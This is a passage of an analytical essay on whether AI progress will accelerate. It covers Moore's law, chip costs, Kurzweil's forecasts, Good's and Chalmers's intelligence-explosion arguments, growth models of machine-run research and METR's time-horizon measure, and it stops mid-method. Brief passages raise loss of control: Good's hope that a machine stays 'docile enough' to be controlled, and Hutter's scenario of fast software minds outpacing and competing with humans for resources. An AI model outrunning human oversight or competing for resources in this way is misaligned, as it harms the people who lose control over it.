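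A simple model shows how much the growth in density depended on adding researchers. In it, density A grows at the rate g = cSA^(−β), where S is the number of researchers, c is a constant and β measures how quickly the work gets harder. For g to stay constant, S must grow at the rate n = βg. If S then stops growing, g falls as g₀/(1 + nt), where g₀ is the growth rate at that moment and t is the time since. An eighteenfold rise in S over this period makes n about 7% a year, so without further growth in S, the growth rate would halve in roughly fifteen years and the doubling time would rise from two years to four.

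Moore's law describes what one industry achieved while it kept increasing its research effort, unlike a law of physics, which holds regardless of how many people work on it. A straight line on the chart therefore does not show that research effort was constant. The number of human researchers cannot grow at 7% a year forever if world population levels off, although machines could take over the research.

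### Better chips and bigger budgets in 2026

For AI, the most useful price is the cost of a given amount of calculation. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that, for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew about 49% a year after inflation (with a margin of 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. But it rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips.

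A longer comparison gives almost the same pace. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. The performance figures are the maximum speeds on each chip's specification sheet. Real programs often run slower because the chip has to wait for data from memory or other chips.

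The amount of calculation used to train the largest language models has grown much faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth since 2020 at five times a year, with a range of four to six, which means a doubling every 5.2 months. Over the same period, the cost of training rose 3.5 times a year. Dividing five by 3.5 gives a yearly increase of about 1.4 times in calculation per dollar, close to the 1.49 measured for chips. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending therefore accounts for more than three-quarters of the growth in training compute, and cheaper calculation accounts for the rest.

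Spending cannot keep growing at that rate for long. A training run that cost $100 million would cost over $50 billion after five years. If budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving as they have, training compute would double every 1.7 years instead of every five months. Growth in chip sales already shows some sign of slowing. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, their share of that new capacity would double annually.

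The same demand has made memory chips scarce in 2026, which has raised the prices of other devices that need them. Memory is scarce because demand has grown faster than factories can expand, not because the technology has gotten worse. In the short run, such a shortage can outweigh the effect of years of technical progress on prices.

### Technologies that improved slowly or stopped

Steady percentage improvement is common outside computing. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) studied 53 technologies and found that costs tend to fall exponentially, but at very different rates. The table compares computing with some of the slower cases in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*. The doubling times for those cases are calculated from the article's growth rates.

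| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training the largest language models | since 2020 | 400% | 5.2 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | 5.6% | 13 years |
| Light per watt from indoor lamps | 1881–2014 | 2.6% | 27 years |
| US corn yield | since 1950 | 2% | 35 years |
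| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | 1900–2000 | 1.5% | 47 years |

Other industries have also grown quickly. The think tank ITIF notes in *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating* that US factories made 4,192 motor vehicles in 1900 and 3.6 million in 1923. That is a doubling every 2.4 years, not much slower than Moore's law. Had that pace continued, they would have made ten billion in 1950, about four for every person alive. ITIF also argues that a computer twice as fast is not twice as valuable, because it mostly does the same jobs a little sooner.

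Travel speed is the closest parallel to clock speed. Ocean liners travelled at about 35 km/h in 1900, and the Boeing 707 flew at 885 km/h in 1958. A forecaster in 1958 had 58 years of rising speeds to extrapolate from, about as many as Moore's law has had since 1965. But the Boeing 787 cruises only a few per cent faster than the 707. If the earlier trend had continued, passengers would now travel at nearly 40,000 km/h. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, but few people would pay what it cost.

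## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Passenger travel stopped getting faster because nothing better replaced the jet airliner. According to Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, computing will not stall in this way, because a new method takes over each time an old one nears its limit. Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on speech recognition and later joined Google, proposed the law in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and set out the argument at length in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). The law underlies his two best-known forecasts, human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045.

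*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea behind Kurzweil's law to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal production. Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Five kinds of computer

Kurzweil sees technology as an evolutionary process that builds on its own results, as when engineers use today's computers to design better ones. Each method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve. When it nears its limit, engineers switch to another and growth continues. Success also attracts money, so he expects the growth rate to rise exponentially too, making overall growth doubly exponential.

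Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators like those of the 1890 US census, relays (switches moved by electromagnets), vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Calculations per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm. Kurzweil predicted that it would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would take over.

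The essay explains the acceleration with a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V = c₁W and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, so dW/dt = c₂V. Both then grow exponentially at the rate c₁c₂. Adding spending on computers, N, changes the second equation to dW/dt = c₂NV and the growth rate to c₁c₂N, so doubling spending doubles the growth rate. The acceleration comes from assuming that spending will keep growing exponentially. The model also leaves out the rising difficulty of research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that each doubling of chip density took far more researchers than it once had.

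Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to the twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

Extended to 2025, this formula requires a doubling time of less than eleven months. It gives a gain in performance per dollar of about 770 times between 2016 and 2025. The actual gain between Nvidia chips sold in those two years was about 37 times, which is five doublings instead of nearly ten. Computing kept improving exponentially, but the acceleration in Kurzweil's formula did not continue.

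### When a chain of S-curves is exponential

Fisher and Severini call Kurzweil's picture a "cascade of S-curves". An example shows which assumptions it depends on. Suppose a series of technologies follow logistic curves with k = 0.5 per year. The first has a ceiling of 1 and reaches its inflection point in year 0. Each successor has a ceiling ten times higher and reaches its inflection point ten years later. The second column of the table gives their combined output, and the other columns each show the output with one assumption changed.

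| Year | Tenfold ceilings, every ten years | Gaps of 10, 20, then 40 years | Nothing after the third | Every ceiling equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 68 | 12 | 61 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 682 | 61 | 110 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 6,822 | 110 | 111 | 4.5 |

In the second column, output grows tenfold every decade, even though every technology in the chain levels off. Between the dates shown, output stays within 15% of a true exponential. In general, if each ceiling is R times the one before and successors arrive D years apart, the chain grows at the rate (ln R)/D. The speed of the individual technologies, k, does not affect this rate as long as k is larger than (ln R)/D.

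The chain grows exponentially only because R and D stay the same. If successors take ever longer to arrive, growth slows, and if they stop arriving, it ends. If their ceilings are no higher than their predecessors', output rises in a straight line. If the gaps between successors keep halving, infinitely many arrive within a finite time and growth becomes hyperbolic. S-curves alone can therefore produce almost any kind of growth.

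Kurzweil needs historical evidence that new technologies arrive in time to sustain exponential growth, but his five computing paradigms include only four transitions. He also chose computing after it had succeeded. In travel, faster technologies also successfully replaced slower ones until 1958.

The sixth paradigm has not arrived on Kurzweil's schedule. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but the AI chips of 2026 are still integrated circuits, a technology more than sixty years old. The evidence from within that technology supports Kurzweil better. Burg and Ausubel found six S-curves in the density of Fairchild and Intel chips, with pauses between them, and these form a chain of the kind he describes.

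### Milestones from the origin of life to the computer

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, extends the acceleration back to the beginning of life. His best-known chart plots major events in evolution and technology, with the years since each event on the horizontal axis and the years until the next one on the vertical axis. The gap between events shrinks from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, and the events lie close to a straight line. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) points out that such axes make large differences between dates look small.

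Such a line means that each gap is a fixed share of the time since the event. Anyone compiling a list can produce one, whatever the events are, by choosing about the same number from each power of ten years before the present. For example, events 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago are separated by gaps of 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each 90% of the age of the earlier event. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) derives the general result and suggests that people choose events this way because recent events interest them more and they merge older ones. Someone writing in 1600 might have listed many events from the previous century that a modern author would reduce to "the Reformation".

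Kurzweil replies that the line does not depend on his own choices. He combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend with more scatter. But the lists were not all independent. Two came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that one of them was an average of thirteen others.

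Better support comes from a separate list that Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, compiled from different sources. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that both Panov's list and Modis's closely fit a hyperbola, not the exponential that Kurzweil claimed. For Modis's list, the number of milestones per year is 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the date, so the rate becomes infinite in 2029. For Panov's list, it becomes infinite in 2027. Korotayev thinks the hyperbolic pattern reflects a real law, though he expects change to slow after the late 2020s.

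The agreement makes it unlikely that one person's choice of events produced the line. But independent authors can share the habit of listing recent events more densely, which would also produce a hyperbola that reaches infinity soon after their own time. Lists written centuries apart would be a better test, because a real acceleration should give roughly the same date in all of them, while a selection habit would give later dates in later lists.

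Kevin Drum (2005), in *The Singularity*, extended Kurzweil's line by about thirty years, to August 2005, and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then. Kurzweil answered that nobody can validly extend such a line, because a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot include future dates. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, adds that these charts are meant to show only that evolution and technology have accelerated in the past. He is right about the mathematics, but the milestone chart therefore doesn't support any date for the singularity.

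Kurzweil bases his forecast on a separate claim, that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. He concludes that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years. His figure is higher because he applies the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade.

The claim can be compared with events since 1991 if the step from the personal computer to the Web counts as one shift. If the rate of such shifts doubled every decade, about seventeen more of that size should have occurred by 2026. Smartphones and language models are plausible candidates, but it is hard to name fifteen others. There is also no agreed rule for counting shifts, so Kurzweil could always propose a longer list.

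### Modis and the peak of 1990

Modis (2002) drew the opposite conclusion from the same milestones. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he combined thirteen lists into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He assumed that all were equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, so the added complexity is inversely proportional to that time. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to these values and preferred the logistic, according to which complexity grew fastest around 1990.

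Modis (2024) notes in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that the exponential and logistic curves fitted about equally well except at the most recent point, which the exponential overestimated. Their forecasts differed greatly. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with the gaps shrinking so quickly that an infinite number of milestones would have arrived by about 2022. The logistic curve predicted the next milestone in 2033 and the one after in 2078. Modis saw no new milestone in the first two decades of the century and took this as confirmation of the logistic curve.

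In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) changed his count of milestones, treating the emergence of AI in 2023 as one comparable to the Internet. That is ten years earlier than the logistic forecast and fourteen years later than the first date predicted by the exponential. The runaway exponential has clearly failed, but Kurzweil never made that forecast and rejects extending the milestones in this way.

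The peak has moved as well. The new fit uses 14 milestones since the domestication of fire and puts the peak just before the arrival of AI, with the next milestone due around 2050. Modis (2026) still thinks that complexity may be at its peak and that change may soon slow down. The peak has stayed close to the present, as one would expect if researchers choose milestones from the viewpoint of their own time. The milestones before the Renaissance all fit an exponential, so the choice of a few recent milestones determines where the curve turns.

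### Allen's complexity brake

In their 2011 essay "The Singularity Isn't Near", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves accepted for the sake of argument that hardware would keep improving, but argued that human-level AI also needs the right software. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they considered three ways to get this software: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none was likely to succeed by 2045.

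Allen and Greaves's main reason was something they called the complexity brake. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their argument that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. A computer chip contains billions of identical transistors, but evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job. In Kurzweil's model, knowledge makes the next advance easier, but Allen and Greaves thought that in brain science it makes the next advance harder, which would mean that c₂ falls as W rises. AI Impacts comments that they offered too little evidence about actual rates of progress to settle the matter.

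In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the answers in the 2005 book. In one of those answers, he calculates that the genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes once compressed, so the brain's design must be about a billion times simpler than the finished organ. The genome does limit how much information people inherit about building a brain. But short instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and an adult brain also contains a lifetime of learning that is not in the genome.

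Allen and Greaves were right about neuroscience. The 2005 book forecast a detailed understanding of every region of the brain within two decades, and nobody has one. They were wrong to expect that slow progress in neuroscience would hold AI back. Engineers built today's language models by training networks on huge amounts of text, which is closest to the third route, building from scratch. The complexity brake may well slow understanding, but engineers built these models without knowing in detail how the brain works, or even how the finished models work.

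### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil usually attaches dates to his forecasts, which makes them easier to check than most. In 2010 he graded his own forecasts for 2009 and counted the large majority as correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong later recruited volunteers to rate Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, and they judged more than half of them false. The table compares some of the clearer forecasts with what happened.

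| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy above 100 by 2019 | 1999 | Below 90 in every country |
| Computers largely invisible by 2019, with images projected onto the retina | 1999 | Did not happen |
| A supercomputer with the brain's speed, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by 2010 | 2001 | Happened in 2013 |
| The same speed for $1,000 around 2023 | 2001 | Not yet in 2026 |
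| Computers that read and understand documents by the 2010s | 2001 | Happened a few years late |
| Machines that make almost any product from cheap raw materials in the 2020s | 2005 | None so far |

Kurzweil's forecasts were most accurate on the speed of large computers and on software that can read, and much less accurate when they depended on medicine, manufacturing or what people would choose to wear. In another essay, he expected displays written directly onto the retina as early as 2009.

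Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is not yet due. He repeated it in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and again gave 2045 as the date of the singularity. The 2029 date was once much earlier than experts typically expected. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports one survey of AI researchers whose median answers fell between 2040 and 2050, and another with a median of 2061. In late 2026, AI outperforms people at many difficult tasks, so 2029 looks much more realistic than the dates from either survey.

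Whether Kurzweil is judged right will depend partly on the standard used. *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016) recounts that the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet him $10,000 that no computer would pass for human before 2030. Kurzweil could win that bet if a machine passed for human in conversation alone, even if it still failed at much of the work people do.

Even if human-level AI arrives by the date Kurzweil predicted, it will be weak evidence for the law of accelerating returns. He expected such AI to come from cheap hardware as fast as a brain, running software based on the brain's own design. The hardware is behind his schedule, and the software was not derived from the brain's design. His model allows for growing budgets, which account for most of the increase in training compute since 2020, but budgets cannot keep growing at that pace for long.

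## Good's argument that machines will design better machines

The statistician I. J. Good argued from what a very intelligent machine could do, whereas Kurzweil's forecasts depend on a growth curve continuing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

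Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He expected it to use a huge artificial neural network, handle language well and learn partly by reinforcement, which describes today's language models quite closely. He also thought the gap between ordinary intelligence and ultraintelligence was small. He claimed, without giving a calculation, that a machine costing twice as much as a human-level one would probably be ultraintelligent. This was his reply to the complaint that people can already make human brains more cheaply by having children.

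### From one better machine to an explosion

Good's reasoning shows that machines can keep improving, but not by how much. People built the first machine, and it designs better than people do, so it can design something better than itself. Its successor can do the same. But suppose the second machine is 10% more intelligent than the first, the third is 5% more intelligent than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines would keep improving forever, but none would be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

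The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), which divides the argument into three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that this AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any human. The third is that the more intelligent AI will lead to superintelligence, as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. A disaster or a decision not to build successors could prevent any of them, and he considers the decision more likely to do so.

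The last premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true and the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, each later machine can be at least 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, and intelligence grows a hundredfold within 49 generations.

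The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains would reach a limit. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that his argument already requires each gain to reach a minimum size. That is correct, but the argument then depends on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers calls this thesis the key issue and doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument for it. His main example is Alan Turing. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

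Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that one example from early computing, when easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the same proportion will hold later. Thorstad adds that Turing's computers had no obvious ability to design anything, and that Turing's own ability may have been far above average rather than slightly above it. Both criticisms are fair. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied the argument by saying that a superteacher could train even better teachers, so there must be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers, who reports the parody, suspects that the limits of pupils' brains would stop it.

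### Growth when machines do the research

The proportionality thesis leaves out how long each generation takes. A simple model adds time. Let A be capability, measured by how much research the machines do in a year, and let R be all the research done so far. Suppose that A = R^r. The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times capability doubles for each doubling of R. If machines do all the research, R grows at the rate A, so

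dR/dt = R^r.

Let A and R both start at 1. One unit of time is then how long the first machines would need, without improving, to match all the research done before them. Solving the equation gives:

- for r = 0.5, R = (1 + t/2)² and A = 1 + t/2;
- for r = 1, R = A = e^t;
- for r = 1.5, R = 1/(1 − t/2)² and A = 1/(1 − t/2)³.

| Time | Capability, r = 0.5 | Capability, r = 1 | Capability, r = 1.5 |
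|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 4.5 | 64 |
| 1.9 | 1.95 | 6.7 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 6 | 22,026 | – |

If r is 0.5, capability grows linearly, and successive doublings take 2, 4 and 8 units of time. If r is 1, every doubling takes 0.69 units. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 21% less time than the one before, so infinitely many occur within two units of time.

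Even at r = 0.5, the machines never stop improving. Each can produce a successor 10% better than itself, but each step takes 10% longer than the last. Superintelligence would still arrive eventually, but it might not arrive "soon after" human-level AI, and Chalmers's argument requires that it does.

Growth eventually slows if r is below 1 and explodes if r is above 1, but the difference matters less in the short run. After five units, capability has grown 38-fold with r at 0.9 and about 2,000-fold with r at 1.1, and either increase would transform research.

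Chalmers traces an older argument to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and quotes a 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Yudkowsky no longer endorses. In that version, computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once computers do that work, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and speed becomes infinite after four years. This argument makes the much stronger assumption that every doubling needs the same amount of work, however advanced computers already are. The research effort behind Moore's law has risen, which contradicts that assumption.

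### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easily caught fish go first. For every billion dollars spent on drug research, adjusted for inflation, US regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that research gets harder because of the problems themselves, so machines would face the same difficulty.

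The objection directly concerns r, but r can stay above 1 even as ideas get harder to find. In the model, the research needed to raise capability by another 1% grows in proportion to A^(1/r). If r is 1.5, then after a tenfold rise in capability the next 1% takes 4.6 times as much research, but the machines do ten times as much research in a year, so growth speeds up. If r is 0.5, the next 1% takes a hundred times as much research, and the growth rate falls to a tenth of what it was.

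Moore's law is one of Thorstad's examples of falling research productivity, yet it implies a high r. Chip density doubled four or five times for each doubling of the research workforce. When a workforce grows exponentially, its cumulative research grows at the same rate, so r for chip density was about 4 or 5.

But a chip with twice as many transistors is not necessarily twice as good at designing chips. If research ability rises as density to the power s, the exponent in the model becomes rs, and with r at 4 or 5, growth explodes only if s is above about 0.2 to 0.25. Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware improves, citing Thompson and colleagues' finding that performance in chess and Go rose only linearly as computing power grew exponentially. If research ability also gained a fixed amount from each doubling of density, growth would not explode at any value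 of r.

But the chess and Go results use Elo ratings, where every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A linear gain in rating is therefore an exponential gain in the odds. Whether intelligence lags behind hardware in these games depends partly on whether we measure intelligence by rating or by odds.

### The choice of scale

Most of Thorstad's objections concern only the growth of intelligence. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines can approach the human level. His hardware objection also questions how intelligence is measured. Anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip must explain in what sense computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

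Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) shows that a change of scale can even create an infinity. He imagines a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily towards 1, the level of perfect play. Intelligence doesn't explode on that scale, but 1/(1 − I), which ranks programs in the same order, goes to infinity as I approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. His preferred formal measure of intelligence also has a maximum, though he doubts that humans are close to it.

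Chalmers accepts that his argument fails on some scales and says it needs to hold on only one that roughly matches what people mean by intelligence. He also states a version without mentioning intelligence. This version needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that people care about and that rises with it, such as scientific reasoning. If better programmers can always create programs that are proportionately better at programming, both abilities will explode.

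The r model avoids part of this problem by measuring the speed of research. Doubling A means machines do the same research in half the time, and relabelling the scale cannot change when they finish. But this measure works only if research by very different minds can be added together, and a million average researchers might never have an idea that one exceptional researcher would.

### Is human level a threshold?

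Walsh expects machines to become more intelligent than people, but he does not expect runaway growth. He argues that human intelligence is only one part of a range that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and that nothing special need happen when a machine passes it. Defenders of the singularity reply that humans are special because only they can design new intelligence. Walsh answers that this reply assumes the point in dispute, that people are clever enough to start an intelligence explosion.

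He is probably right that there is no sharp threshold. Chalmers also allows that, in principle, a machine well below human level could start improving itself. Human ability still matters because improving the machines has little effect while people do most of the research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add the research done by machines to the research done by people. If people do 100 units and machines do one, doubling the machines' capability adds only 1% to the total. If machines do 10,000 units, it almost doubles the total. The feedback therefore strengthens gradually as machines come to do most of the research.

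Walsh also doubts that speed is enough. However fast a dog thinks, he says, it is unlikely to play chess. Chalmers had already pointed out, in reply to McDermott, that speed could greatly extend what capable minds achieve. In his example, a being that did in one second what hundreds of brilliant scientists did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond any human. The two claims are compatible, since speed increases what a mind can do with the abilities it already has.

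Walsh's strongest argument is that a machine can be good at a task without being good at improving itself. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but people still designed the learning algorithms. That has since begun to change. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that discovered algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%. The gain is small, but it is the kind of improvement Walsh thought might not follow from skill at other tasks.

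### What people would notice

Hutter considers who would notice an explosion in a society of software minds. If faster computers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the insiders notice nothing unless they look at the outside world, which appears to slow down. To people outside, the minds become too fast to follow. Outsiders can record events and study them in slow motion, but they fall further behind. Because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, the society might eventually look to them more like a physical process than a civilisation. If it expands by turning more matter into computers, they will also have to compete with it for resources.

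Chalmers thinks both groups would notice more than this. Some processes inside would probably not speed up, so the insiders could compare themselves with those. Better algorithms would also change how the insiders think as well as how fast. Outsiders would see the effects on their own world, and they could judge some results, such as whether a new drug works, without understanding how the machines found them.

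Hutter also doubted that better algorithms alone could cause an explosion if computing power stayed fixed. Researchers now call this possibility a software intelligence explosion. It could happen quickly, because nobody would have to wait for new chip factories.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks starts from the fact that if nine-tenths of a program becomes infinitely fast but the rest cannot speed up, the whole program runs at most ten times faster. The same limit applies to research if people must still do a tenth of the work. The r model's assumption that research speeds up in proportion to A would then fail. But better machines may also take over more of the work, so *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the share of tasks that only humans can do as shrinking when AI improves. If that share falls from a tenth to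 a hundredth, the maximum speed-up rises from ten times to a hundred.

Human labour is only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists shortages of data and of the computing power needed to run experiments, train new models and run the AI researchers.

Physical limits must stop any intelligence explosion eventually. Thorstad points to the heat that dense chips produce and to transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Walsh adds that some problems get harder so quickly with size that even exponentially faster computers cannot solve large cases of them. Chalmers agrees that limits exist but would be surprised if evolution had happened to stop close to them. His reply is reasonable. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, as Chalmers suggests for illustration, a limit at a thousand times would not prevent it.

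### Estimates of r and of the need for computing power

Whitfill and Wu describe progress in algorithms with the equation

dA/dt = θA^φF(K, L)^λ.

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant, and F is the research effort, which combines computing power for experiments, K, with human or AI labour, L. If φ is below 1, each percentage improvement gets harder as algorithms improve. If λ is below 1, doubling the research effort less than doubles the pace of progress, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work. When AI labour can replace experiments easily enough, growth explodes if φ + λ is greater than 1. For φ below 1, this is the same as the ratio r = λ/(1 − φ) being greater than 1.

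Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho examined this condition in 2024. Whitfill and Wu report that the three found it possible that r is above 1, but that the evidence was imperfect and differed from one field to another. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI automates AI research. Davidson's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress at recent rates into less than one year, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten. Both works rely heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and his colleagues published in 2024, so they are not independent evidence that r is high.

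Even a high r may not be enough for an explosion if research also needs more computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace computing power. Suppose labour grows a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed, and the two start out equally important. Research effort then grows 30-fold if σ is 2, tenfold if σ is 1, and only twofold if σ is 0.5. Whenever σ is below 1, fixed computing power limits research effort, however much labour is added. An explosion would then require φ to be above 1, so that improvements get easier as algorithms get better. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, partly because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

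They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will raise its computing power per employee by σ%. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means that labour can easily replace computing power.

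Their other version counts experiments close to the size of the best current models, which became more expensive as the models grew. The estimate of σ was then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

The data are weak, especially for the version based on large experiments. Whitfill and Wu did not have figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. The ratio comes from a single press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Using a fixed ratio makes the number of large experiments the same for every company in every year, and they warn that their estimate could be badly wrong. The data also end before AI did much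 of the research, and only measurements from 2026 begin to cover the period when it does.

The conflicting estimates reflect a disagreement about how large an experiment must be to test a new idea. Eth and Davidson answer the bottleneck objection by arguing that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so research could keep accelerating on the same computers. Their argument holds if small experiments are enough. If researchers must test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, better algorithms will not increase the number of tests, because developers will use the same improvements to build larger models and the tests will have to grow too.

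## METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete

Good's argument depends on machines that can do long and difficult work, such as AI research, without help. Most AI tests can track progress towards this only for a limited time, because their scores stop at 100%. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a measure with no upper limit, called the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

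The horizon of the best public models rose from two seconds in 2019 to as much as 27 hours in late 2026. METR's chart of that rise has become one of the main pieces of evidence cited for exponential progress in AI. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasters of the AI Futures Project think no other benchmark is as good for extrapolating to very capable AI.

### From test results to a time horizon

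Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty.

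For most of the tasks, the researchers timed skilled professionals, who averaged about five years of experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes 40 minutes and another takes 90, the task counts as 60 minutes long. For 21 tasks without usable times, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

AI agents then attempted the same tasks. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it run commands and see the results. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and the researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent, they fitted the curve

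p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The fit finds β, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%.

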